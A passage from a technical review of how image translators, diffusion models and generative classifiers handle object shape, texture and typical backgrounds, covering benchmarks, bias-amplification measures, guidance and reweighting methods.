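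The scores may favour GANimorph, because DeepLabV3 uses the same widely spaced sampling as GANimorph's discriminator. A pixel can also be labelled "dog" even if the dog is badly drawn. On photographs of whole animals, GANimorph sometimes left out the tail or the hindquarters.

An artificial task with known answers gives more direct evidence about shape. One set of pictures showed regular polygons under a distorted grid of dots, and the other showed polygons with the same kind of distortion under a regular grid. The error for each polygon is the largest distance from a point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. When the models turned distorted polygons into regular ones, the average error was 10% of the picture's width for GANimorph and 21% for CycleGAN. In the opposite direction, which required inferring the distortion from the dots, GANimorph's error was 20%, and CycleGAN failed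 to produce a polygon.

Gokaslan and colleagues still had to balance the cycle term. Too much weight on it kept the model from changing shapes, and too little caused training to collapse or the model to invent objects. *SPatchGAN* (2021) also targeted shape changes, but did so by replacing decisions about individual patches with statistics of the discriminator's features. It reported larger shape changes with fewer constraints on the generator.

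### Difficulty with shape is not reliance on texture

A translator that gives a dog a cat's fur but doesn't change its skull may have learned that fur is what makes a cat. It may also have learned what cats look like, but the penalty for reshaping the skull is too high. The output looks the same in both cases.

The evidence suggests that CycleGAN handles texture better than shape because of its cycle-consistency loss. CUT, which used the same kind of generator and discriminator without that loss, changed images much more. The patch discriminator does come close to equating texture with class, since it judges patches rather than whole animals, but users discard it after training.

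*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that when shape and texture conflict, generative models rely much more on shape than conventional convolutional classifiers do. A model can therefore be poor at changing an object's shape and still use shape to tell a cow from a camel, much as most people can recognise a camel but would struggle to draw one.

### Diffusion models and the third trouser leg

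Diffusion models can fail at overall structure even though they have no patch discriminator and, when they generate a picture from noise, no original layout to preserve. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain how in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

They start from the fact that a perfectly trained denoiser would only reproduce its training pictures. Its estimate of the clean picture is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how well each one fits the noisy picture. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to a single picture, and the process ends there. Real models generate new pictures, so they must fall short of this optimum in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli propose two restrictions that come with convolutional networks. The estimate for each pixel uses only a window around that pixel, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture.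 The best denoiser under these restrictions has an exact formula. In the notation used earlier, with noise of strength σ, its estimate for pixel p is

x̂₀(p) = Σ_i w_i c_i, with w_i ∝ exp(−‖P(p) − P_i‖² / 2σ²)

Here P(p) is the noisy window around p, the P_i are all the windows of that size in the training pictures, c_i is the central pixel of P_i, and the weights add up to 1. Distant parts of the picture can end up matching patches from different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic. Suppose the training set contains one black picture and one white one, and the window is 3 by 3 pixels. The formula then generates a huge number of black-and-white patterns. In each pattern, every pixel has the majority colour of its window.

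Kamb and Ganguli started the formula and the trained convolutional models from the same noise. For the best version on each of four datasets of small images, the formula predicted the models' individual outputs with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. They fitted only the size of the window, which starts wide and shrinks to less than about five pixels late in the process.

That late window explains a common error. Models trained on small pictures of clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula made the same mistakes from the same noise. Areas more than a few pixels apart develop into legs without information about how many legs the picture already has. A small window can get the edge of a leg right as easily as the weave of the cloth, so the weakness here is in the number and arrangement of parts more than in shape itself.

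In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) agree that the windows exist but trace them to the data. They show that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, relies on similar windows. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) gives the filter behind their argument, which in the present notation is

W = U diag(λ_k / (λ_k + σ²)) Uᵀ

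The columns of U are the dataset's principal components, the patterns along which its pictures vary most, and λ_k is the variance along pattern k. Each row of W contains the weights of all the pixels in the estimate of one pixel. When σ² is 10, the filter keeps 91% of a pattern with variance 100 and 9% of a pattern with variance 1. When σ² falls to 0.01, it keeps at least 99% of both, and W is close to the identity matrix, which estimates each pixel from that pixel alone. The window therefore shrinks as the noise falls, whatever the architecture.

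In varied photographs, neighbouring pixels have the strongest correlations, so the window of pixels that influence a given pixel is compact. In a collection of aligned faces, those pixels form a pattern resembling a face. Lukoianov and colleagues also added an artificial W-shaped correlation to a set of training pictures, and the trained model's window spread out accordingly. The model thus picked up a correlation unrelated to the pictures' subject.

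The two accounts suggest different remedies for extra limbs. If the architecture causes the narrow window, a network that can use a wider area of the image late in generation should make fewer such errors. If the data cause it, changing only the architecture should help less, and the errors should be rarer in datasets where limbs always appear in the same places, because their pixels are then correlated. This second prediction is an inference from Lukoianov and colleagues' result.

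Kamb and Ganguli's own experiments give some support to both. On aligned faces, a network whose window could cover the whole picture used each pixel's position and drew better-structured faces than a network limited to 17 by 17 pixels. On the other datasets, the same network used position only near the borders. When they tested a model with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture exchange information, the formula's median r² fell to 0.77. The model often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the formula predicted.

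Many newer diffusion models are transformers, which rely on attention throughout. In *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) restricted trained transformers to a limited number of patches and measured how much the denoising suffered. The error fell quickly as they added patches, so these models also work mostly from limited context. Under heavy noise, the nearest patches worked about as well as those with the most attention, or better. Under light noise, the patches that attention selected for each picture were clearly more useful, and they didn't have to be neighbours. A transformer can therefore take one trouser leg into account while it finishes another, which a fixed window of five pixels rules out. The study measured only denoising error, so it doesn't show how often this prevents a third leg.

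### Tests of newer generators and editors

In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prompted six text-to-image models, including Imagen 4.0 Ultra and GPT Image 1, for objects with a given colour, texture or shape. A detector located each object, a vision-language model named the attribute, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 1. On simple prompts, the six models scored 0.55 to 0.63 for colour, 0.43 to 0.50 for texture and 0.25 to 0.35 for shape. Shape was also the weakest of the three for every model on human-written prompts, and on the simple prompts when a different model did the judging. But the scores agree only weakly with human ratings (a correlation of 0.22 over all categories), and some of the gap may be because the judging models are worse at naming shapes than colours.

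*PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoids such judges by comparing each output pixel by pixel with the one correct answer. Its 1,920 generated editing problems use simple shapes. The score is the number of correctly edited pixels divided by the number of pixels that either needed editing or changed when they shouldn't have, averaged over several colour tolerances. Nano Banana 2, the best of the 11 editors overall, scored 30.4% on recolouring a shape and 6.1% on geometric changes such as moving, rotating or stretching it. GPT-Image-2 scored 29.0% and 11.1%.

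Not every colour task was easier than every shape task, though. Both editors did much better at removing a shape (45.8% and 50.6%) than at recolouring one. They did about as badly at blending colours (5.3% and 6.4%) as at geometry, and GPT-Image-2 scored only 1.4% on colour gradients. Its average over all colour tasks was 13.8%, little more than its score for geometry. These results suggest that editors do badly at exact calculation, whether of positions or colours. The benchmark also doesn't test textures such as fur, or whether an editor can turn a cat into a convincing dog.

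Human ratings of more ordinary edits suggest something similar. In *TECCI* (2026), the highest overall scores on one set of pictures were above 30% for changes to a picture's style or its subject's appearance. They were about 20% for changes to what the subject is, changes to the background, and edits that need reasoning or imagination. These harder categories involve much besides shape, so this is at most indirect evidence.

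### What the Fréchet Inception Distance can miss

Besides rewarding translators that change what a picture shows, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) may overlook a failure to change a shape. To calculate the score, researchers pass real and generated pictures through Inception V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the activations of a late layer. They then compare the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two groups:

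FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

The subscripts stand for real and generated images, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and lower scores are better. Park and colleagues explain that the activations come from a layer that averages each feature over the image, which discards the feature's location.

For a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (s_r − s_g)², where s is the standard deviation. Suppose a feature responds to dog fur, with a mean of 10 among real dogs and 4 among cats, and a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Untranslated cats score 36, while cats given dog fur but left with cat bodies could score 0. The full FID uses 2,048 features, some of which surely respond to shape, so the result depends on how strongly those features respond. GoogLeNet, an earlier Inception version, favoured texture on the cue-conflict images. This is indirect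 evidence about Inception V3, and Kim and colleagues show that the "texture" in some of those images still contains recognisable outlines of the source object.

Gokaslan and colleagues found that ResNet-50 and an older segmentation network both classified CycleGAN's translated cats and dogs as the target animal, although people saw no successful translation. They did not test FID this way, but FID depends on the features of a similar classifier, so changes that people cannot see could also improve it. *Human-Aligned Generative Perception* (2025) reports that when such classifiers steer a diffusion model towards a new shape, they often produce fine-grained artefacts instead, which the paper attributes to the classifiers' reliance on local texture.

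## Whether text-to-image models tie objects to their usual surroundings

A perfect model of the earlier cow pictures would put 95% of its cows on grass, so drawing grass for the prompt "a cow" is not in itself a mistake. The prompt "a cow on sand" is more informative because it specifies the background. A perfect model would draw sand every time, so any cow on grass is an error.

### Prompts for unusual combinations

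In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that conflict with a model's associations. They say one concept contextually contradicts another if the model associates the first with something incompatible with the second. A butterfly can sit in a beehive, but models associate butterflies with flowers, and a prompt for a butterfly in a beehive often produced an image of one on a flower.

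Huberman and colleagues took 500 prompts from Whoops!, an existing collection whose creators described two things that commonly occur together and then replaced one with something less compatible. They picked out 100 especially difficult prompts as a separate test. They also built ContraBench, for which ChatGPT proposed contradictory prompts and people kept 40 clear cases, including "A cow grazing on a city rooftop".

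The researchers tested two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and a version of FLUX with their own remedy. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched its prompt, and they multiplied the ratings by 20.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX | FLUX with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! (500) | 82.6 | 78.9 | 85.1 |
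| Difficult subset (100) | 55.7 | 44.3 | 62.1 |
| ContraBench (40) | 57.5 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| Simple, ordinary prompts | not reported | 93.5 | 93.1 |

A score of 60 means the picture has the main subjects, but an important attribute or action is missing or wrong. The scores are averages, so they don't show how often a model failed. The low scores on the difficult subset partly reflect how the researchers chose it. Many prompts also test something other than surroundings, such as "A square apple" or "A crab with four claws". The full Whoops! set is probably the best guide to how the models handle unusual requests in general, and both did fairly well on it.

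### When the usual setting takes over

An object's usual setting often overrides the prompt in the first few denoising steps. When FLUX was given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", its early estimates of the final picture already contained a night sky and a moon. Later steps add detail but rarely revise the layout. This fits the earlier account of denoising, in which the best estimate under heavy noise is an average of many possible pictures, since the average of pictures of howling wolves is dark.

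The remedy changes the prompt during generation. GPT-4o identifies the conflict and writes up to three prompts, each for a range of steps. GPT-4o's instructions assign layout and main colours to the first three of FLUX's 50 steps, shape and pose to the next four, and the object's identity and material to the steps after that. For "A polar bear in a desert", FLUX receives only "A desert" for two steps and then the full prompt. For the wolf and the bat, the prompts start with a dog and a bird, which have the right shapes but aren't associated with night, so the scene stays in daylight when the animals later turn into a wolf and a bat.

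GPT-4o both wrote the staged prompts and judged the results, but 61 human raters also found an improvement, judging that the staged version matched the prompt better than plain FLUX in 81% of comparisons. Of the remaining failures, 63% came from a badly chosen substitute and 33% from things the model can't draw well under any prompt. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so FLUX must already have been able to draw many of the combinations it failed to produce from the plain prompt.

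A model can also get the setting wrong because it pays too little attention to the background. Deng, Mould and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Object-Background Compositional T2I via Dynamic Spatial Guidance and Multi-Path Pruning*, address this by generating the background separately and blending it into the main picture during the early steps:

z′ = z + λ · M · (z_bg − z)

Here z is the model's compressed, noisy version of the picture and z_bg is the corresponding version of the background. The mask M is close to 1 in areas the model associates with background words, and λ shrinks to zero as denoising proceeds. The method also runs several attempts from different noise and drops the weaker ones along the way.

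With this method, FLUX's pictures contained 64% of the things named in the prompts, up from 61%, as measured by an object detector. For SDXL, an older model, the share rose from 55% to 59%, while the time per picture rose from 4 to 37 seconds. These results don't separate usual pairings of subject and scene from unusual ones, so they mostly show that models leave out parts of long prompts.

Objects with different usual backgrounds rarely appear together in training data. *DOS* (2025) counted captions in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Of the captions that mention a crab or an octopus, 0.914% mention both. For a giraffe or a dolphin, the figure is 0.029%, or 11 of 37,966 captions.

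### Results for newer models

Stronger models still do worse on unusual requests, though the best ones lose less. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The first follows an ordinary law of nature or society, the second alters the law and describes the visible result, and the third gives only the altered law. Every model they tested, including Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0, scored lower on the altered versions. Nano Banana Pro's score fell comparatively little. SANA 1.5, a weaker open model, scored 0.82 out of 1 on the ordinary version, 0.35 when the prompt described the result, and 0.23 when it gave only the altered law.

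The scoring rule widens the gap by counting a scenario's altered versions as zero if the model scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version. SANA averaged 0.82 on the ordinary versions, so it can have scored below 0.5 on at most 36% of the scenarios. Without the rule, its 0.35 on the altered versions could have been at most 0.71, which is still below 0.82, so some of the drop is real.

Altered laws test reasoning as well as association, so Lei and colleagues also asked for rare combinations that required no reasoning. All the models did worse on these too. Replacing common nouns with equivalent descriptions improved the scores, as one would expect if the association is partly with the word itself.

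The setting may be easier to change than other things that usually accompany a subject. *ContextBias* (2026) covers 66,240 pictures from four models, using 1,656 prompts and 92 roles. When the prompt placed a person in a setting unrelated to their role, the scene and camera framing adapted more than the clothing and tools did, and the usual attributes often became more frequent. A chef on a beach who still wears a white hat would fit this pattern. Such a picture doesn't contradict its prompt, but it shows that changing only the background may leave other incidental features in place.

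### Reproducing a correlation or strengthening it

Researchers have measured the strengthening of correlations, or amplification, most carefully for gender and occupation. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, define it as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among generated pictures for an occupation and T is the percentage among its training pictures. The measure is positive when the generated pictures are further from an even split. In their example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

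That comparison includes training captions that differ from the prompt. Women appear in 40% of the engineer pictures whose captions state the person's gender, but in only 10% of those whose captions don't. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender either, so 10% is the appropriate comparison and the amplification is zero. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

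Seshadri and colleagues compared gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures with that in its training data for 62 occupations, generating 500 pictures for each of four prompts per occupation. The model amplified the imbalance by an average of 12.57 points, measured against all captions that mention the occupation. Amplification fell to 8.66 points when they left out captions that state gender, to 6.76 when they used the captions most similar to the prompts, and to 4.35 when they did both. Amplification was 0.68 points when they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

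The last figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions state the gender and the model follows them. Among captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from how the comparison was made, though a small part may be real.

The same thing could happen with backgrounds. Suppose 20 of the 25 captions for cows on sand mention the sand, but only 75 of the 475 captions for cows on grass mention the grass. That leaves 405 captions that name no setting, and 400 of those pictures (98.8%) show grass. A model that drew grass 98.8% of the time for "a cow" would match those pictures exactly, but it would appear to amplify the 95% rate across all 500 pictures by 3.8 points. Seshadri and colleagues didn't test backgrounds, and their results cover only two early versions of Stable Diffusion.

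### How guidance favours typical pictures

Classifier-free guidance can strengthen a correlation even in a model that has learned the data exactly. At each step it replaces the model's estimate of the clean picture with

x̂(no prompt) + w · [x̂(prompt) − x̂(no prompt)]

With w = 1 this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and guidance uses w > 1. At each noise level, the guided step moves the picture towards higher p(x) · p(y|x)^w, so it favours pictures that strongly indicate the prompt y.

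In the 1,000 cow and camel pictures, grass and sand are equally common. If only the background is visible, the probability of "cow" is 0.95 for grass and 0.05 for sand. With w = 1, the odds of grass over sand for a cow are 19 to 1, so grass has a 95% probability. With w = 2, the odds are 19² = 361 to 1, and the probability is 99.7%.

The effect nearly disappears once the animal is clearly visible. With the shape evidence assumed earlier, a cow-shaped animal has a 98% probability of being a cow on sand and nearly 100% on grass, so doubling w raises the share of grass only from 95% to 95.1%. By this simplified calculation, guidance strengthens the bias toward grass mostly early in generation, when noise hides the animal but not the large areas of green or brown.

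Guidance doesn't always make rare cases worse. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, tested it on rare combinations in two artificial datasets of points rather than pictures. They measured the distance between generated and correct points, where lower is better. On one dataset, guidance raised the median distance from 0.73 to 1.56 because it pulled samples towards the common cases. On the other, where the unguided model was already poor, it lowered the distance from 4.79 to 4.08.

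### Which attributes a model learns first

Experiments with simple shapes suggest that a diffusion model learns backgrounds early. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) define the signal of an attribute as how much a picture changes when that attribute changes. They trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the training data lacked. The models learned colour faster when the colours contrasted more, and size faster when the sizes differed more.

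Early in training, the models drew a class they had seen instead of the new combination. They drew small red circles if size had the stronger signal and large blue ones if colour did. Most later learned the new combination. In a version with three attributes, the model learned background colour first, then the object's size, then its colour. Changing grass to sand alters most of the pixels in a photograph, so the background has a strong signal by this measure.

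Distance from the training data also matters. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found that models learned combinations that differed from a training class in one attribute by about the 20th pass through the data. Those that differed in two took until about the 40th, and the ability then appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If a model needs n separate abilities and has probability p of acquiring each at any step, the probability that it has them all after t steps is

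(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 3, this is 26% after 20 steps and 87% after 60.

Even after longer training, a model whose only small training shapes were triangles drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on added combinations either failed to fix this or made the model forget what it had learned before.

Captions that leave out the usual attribute have a similar effect. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the captions for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle. As they removed it from more captions, the result shifted from blue through purple to red. Captions that say "cow" without mentioning the grass could tie the word to grass in the same way.

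A model may have an ability even when a prompt fails to show it. In Park and colleagues' experiments, directly adjusting the network's internal features produced small blue circles in every run after about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts didn't work until about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never did. This fits the success of staged prompts with FLUX.

### When to stop training

Diffusion models can produce combinations of attributes that never occur in their training data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained models on data in which every attribute was perfectly correlated with the others. For example, in a set of 34,998 simple shapes, each kind of shape always had the same colour, size range and orientation range.

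They saved the model at different points in training and used a nearly perfect classifier to count new combinations among its outputs. Early in training, the model produced many new combinations, but the pictures were poor. In a middle period it produced fewer, and the pictures looked more like the data. By the end it reproduced the data almost exactly, and new combinations were rare. The useful middle period fell at roughly 10 to 100 passes through the data for the shapes, and 450 to 800 for one set of faces.

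Scimeca and colleagues used these pictures to make classifiers less dependent on shortcuts. They trained groups of 100 classifiers to match the labels on the original data but disagree with each other on the generated pictures. Without the generated pictures, all 100 classifiers for the shapes relied on colour. With them, most still did, and at most 11 in 100 relied mainly on something else. In the groups with 11 such classifiers, average accuracy on data like the original fell from 100% to about 79%. Real pictures of the missing combinations were only slightly more useful, with up to 16 in 100 classifiers relying mainly on something other than colour.

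Scimeca and colleagues advise stopping training early, while Okawa and colleagues recommend training beyond the point where the model fits its data, because they worked with different kinds of data. Okawa and colleagues labelled each attribute separately and included classes that differed in only one, so the model could learn to control each attribute and then combine them. Scimeca and colleagues' data never separated the attributes, and their model had no prompt for requesting a combination. A model that fits such data perfectly cannot produce new combinations, so they appear only while the fit is incomplete.

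Because the cow pictures include 25 cows on sand, training longer with captions that name the background is probably better than stopping early. If the set had no such exceptions, stopping early might produce some cows on unusual backgrounds, but nobody could control which ones, and picture quality would be lower.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

Another remedy changes how much each training picture counts. If the user wants class and background to be independent, the weight for a class y and background b is

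w = p(y) / p(y|b)

Half of the 1,000 pictures show cows, but only 5% of the pictures with sand do, so each cow on sand gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. Each cow on grass gets 0.5/0.95 = 0.526. The 25 cows on sand count for 250 in total, the same as the 475 cows on grass. A model that receives only the word "cow" would learn to draw each background half the time. If the prompt also gives the background, the weights instead make the rare combinations count more in training.

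Sakurai and Yamanishi apply such weights to a model that someone has already trained, which avoids starting again. Where ε is the noise added to a training example and ε̂ is the existing model's prediction of it, they train the new model to predict

ε̂ + ηw(ε − ε̂)

where η sets the size of the correction. This resembles a "doubly robust" estimator in statistics, which can tolerate errors in one of its two parts. If the existing model is already correct, wrong weights do no harm on average. If the weights are correct, the change goes in the right direction even when the model is wrong.

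They prove that the expected error can't rise as long as ηw stays below 2. With η = 1, they therefore cap the weights at 1.9, far below the 10 that a cow on sand should get. The formula also implies that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the remaining error is (1 − ηw) times the original. The error falls to 47% of its original size for cows on grass but only to 90%, with the opposite sign, for cows on sand, so the guarantee is weakest for the rare cases the method is meant to help.

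In practice it did better than this suggests. On the harder artificial dataset, it lowered the median distance for rare combinations from 4.79 to 3.66. Training a weighted model from scratch did about as well but took 100 to 200 passes through the data instead of 40.

The method assumes that every combination occurs in the data. If no cow ever stood on sand, p(cow | sand) would be zero, the weight would be undefined, and there would be no picture to apply it to. The method also assumes that the recorded attributes account for every source of the correlation, so someone has to label the backgrounds. Even where these assumptions hold, giving 25 pictures a large weight doesn't add new examples of cows to the data.

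Sakurai and Yamanishi ran their real-data tests on law students' records and numerical summaries of online comments, not images, with one run each. In the law student test, which predicted who would pass the bar exam, adding training data from the corrected model narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between white and non-white students from 51 to 44 percentage points. Duplicating the misclassified examples instead narrowed it to 31, but reduced overall accuracy slightly more. They didn't try extra data from an uncorrected diffusion model, so the improvement may not have come from the reweighting.

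## What generative models know when they are used as classifiers

Text-to-image models often give an object its usual setting even when the prompt asks for another. But when used as classifiers, several of these models rely more on shape and less on background than ordinary classifiers do. This is the best evidence against the idea that generative models favour incidental features, although some newer results support that idea.

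### Classifying by removing noise

Bayes' rule turns a model of p(x|y) into a classifier, but a diffusion model doesn't give p(x|y) exactly. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) uses the model's denoising error instead.

Take a picture of a cow on sand. The procedure first adds random noise to it. The model then estimates the clean picture twice from the same noisy copy, once with the prompt "a photo of a cow" and once with "a photo of a camel". The squared difference between each estimate and the original is the error for that prompt. After many repetitions with new noise of different strengths, the classifier averages the errors:

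E(y) = average over σ and ε of w(σ) · ‖x₀ − x̂₀(x₀ + σε, y)‖²

Here x₀ is the original image, σε is the added noise, x̂₀ is the model's estimate of x₀ under prompt y, and w(σ) is the weight for that noise strength. The classifier returns the class with the smallest E(y). Other versions compare the predicted noise with the added noise, which is equivalent to the same calculation with different weights.

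The method works because the right prompt helps the model fill in what the noise has hidden. If a blurry brown shape could be either animal, the prompt "cow" moves the estimate towards a cow, which lowers the error if the picture shows one. With suitable weights, the average error gives a bound on −log p(x|y), so the smallest error roughly identifies the class that makes the picture most probable. Clark and Jaini chose weights that fall steeply as the noise increases.

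The method is slow. Random variation in the noise can hide the small difference between two prompts, but testing every class on the same noisy copies cuts the number of samples needed about a hundredfold. Dropping implausible classes early cuts the computation by another factor of eight to ten. Even then, the model typically has to denoise a picture dozens of times per class, so the paper presents the method as a way to study models rather than as a practical classifier.

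### Shape bias at the human level

Jaini and colleagues tested three text-to-image models on the cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. The third, Parti, generates a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, so it gives p(x|y) directly, without added noise. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. People averaged 96%, and individuals ranged from 92% to 99%.

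CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, had a shape bias of 57% when it used 80 wordings of each prompt. With only the wording that the generative models used ("A bad photo of a" followed by the class), its shape bias was 80%. Part of the gap between CLIP and the generative models therefore comes from the prompts.

Clark and Jaini found that Imagen named the shape correctly in 84.4% of all the cue-conflict images they used, compared with 72.5% for Stable Diffusion and 51.6% for CLIP. Shape bias alone does not show this, because a model can have a high shape bias and still recognise few shapes.

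The generative models weren't better at recognising objects in general. Across 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures, Imagen's accuracy was 71%, the same as CLIP's with 80 prompt wordings, while one version of ViT-22B reached 80%.

### Whether the generative objective is responsible

These models differ from ordinary classifiers in much more than their objective. They learned from huge collections of captioned pictures, and the two diffusion models were also trained to remove noise. Jaini and colleagues added noise to the training pictures of an ordinary ResNet-50, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they also added noise to the test pictures, its shape bias rose to 78%, but its accuracy on the 17 sets fell from 56% to 43%, so the noise removed useful information along with the texture.

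Imagen generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it with further models. The researchers used only the first stage as a classifier, so they had to shrink every test picture to that size, which removes fine texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) shrank pictures in the same way, or blurred them, before giving them to a version of CLIP with a shape bias of 60%. The stronger the blur, the higher its shape bias, and they conclude that the loss of detail alone can account for Imagen's score.

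The result was the same for error consistency, which measures whether a model and people get the same pictures wrong (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Imagen had held the record at 0.31. With no generative objective or further training, the CLIP model scored 0.28 on the original pictures, 0.35 on pictures shrunk to Imagen's size and 0.37 with the best blur.

The shrinking can't explain the other two results, because Stable Diffusion was given 512 by 512 pixel images and Parti 256 by 256. Noise can't explain Parti's 92% either. All three models had large-scale pretraining, but so did CLIP. Different causes may have raised the three scores, and these comparisons can't separate them.

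*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* better isolates the effect of the training objective. It uses a network that both classifies images, p(y|x), and models the images themselves, p(x). The researchers trained 11 versions with the same design and data, varying only the balance between the two objectives. Shape bias rose steadily as the generative share increased, reaching about 70% in the best mixed models, well above ResNet-50. The purely generative version's score means little, because its training didn't teach it the categories. The generative objective therefore seems to raise shape bias, although 70% is far below Imagen's 99%.

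The human figure of 96% may also overstate people's preference for shape. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the cue-conflict images. People's agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people often can't tell what a texture is meant to be, some of the 96% reflects unclear textures.

### Training both kinds of classifier from scratch

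Cue-conflict images test only shape and texture. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested backgrounds and other spurious correlations directly. They trained the diffusion models and the ordinary classifiers from scratch on each dataset to rule out an advantage from pretraining. They also tuned the ordinary classifiers without using information about the rare groups.

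The four image datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon and FMoW. The CelebA task is to tell whether a person is blond, and few of the blond people are men. Camelyon has microscope slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite pictures, with test pictures from a different period than the training pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Best alternative" is the best of three methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious correlations.

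| Dataset and measure | Standard training | Best alternative | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon, new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW, worst region in new period | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

The generative classifier did best on all four datasets, though on CelebA it only narrowly beat a method that balances the classes. On ordinary test pictures, it was more accurate on Waterbirds (96.8% against 88.8% for standard training), Camelyon and FMoW, and slightly less accurate on CelebA.

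The Waterbirds gap is smaller when the comparison is with a stronger ordinary classifier. Roder and Schweighofer's standard network, described earlier, reached 74.9% in the worst group, probably because it started from pretrained weights. The generative classifier, trained from scratch, does only slightly better. Li and colleagues also plotted worst-group accuracy against ordinary accuracy for many models. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same line as the ordinary ones, so their worst-group accuracy was about what one would expect from their higher overall accuracy. On CelebA they were above the line, which is better evidence that they rely less on the incidental feature.

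The diffusion models also relied partly on pretraining, since they worked on images compressed by a network trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still nearly twice the figure for standard training. On Camelyon, the linear compression did better than the pretrained network, at 93.8%.

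The diffusion model was also much larger than ResNet-50, with 395 million parameters against 26 million. Larger ordinary networks, up to ResNet-152, did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. Even ResNet-152 is far smaller than the diffusion model, so this control covers only part of the difference in size. On a text dataset of online comments, the generative and ordinary classifiers had the same architecture and number of parameters. The generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy (61.4% against 35.7%) but lower overall accuracy (79.8% against 91.4%).

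### Why the generative objective might help

Li and colleagues think that ordinary training stops too early on the common cases. Once a classifier has learned that grass means cow, it gets most cow pictures right and has little left to learn from them, whereas a generative model still has to learn the rest of the picture. With the usual loss, the gradient on the classifier's score for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives that class. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so the picture has a fiftieth of its earlier effect on that score.

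They tested this on the online comments by tracking the size of the gradient through training. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from comments that fit the spurious correlation soon fell to almost nothing. The gradient from the exceptions started high and eventually fell too. In the generative classifier, the two gradients stayed similar in size and rose slightly.

This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. As the paper notes, the gradient of a generative model never reaches zero for a single example, because the model can always make that example more probable. A model that kept learning irrelevant details could show the same pattern. The test also used text, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens with image backgrounds.

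Li and colleagues also trained the text model to predict both the comment, p(x), and its label, p(y|x). Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than when the model was trained to predict the label alone. The advantage appeared only when the model was trained to predict the comment given its label, p(x|y). In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, by contrast, adding p(x) raised shape bias. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different data and measured different things, but they show that adding a generative objective doesn't remove every shortcut.

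### A worked example with two features

A small example from Li and colleagues shows when a generative classifier ignores an incidental feature and when it doesn't. The class y is either +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve with mean y and standard deviation 0.15. The incidental feature equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the other 10%. (The full example also has about a thousand features of pure noise, which this calculation leaves out.)

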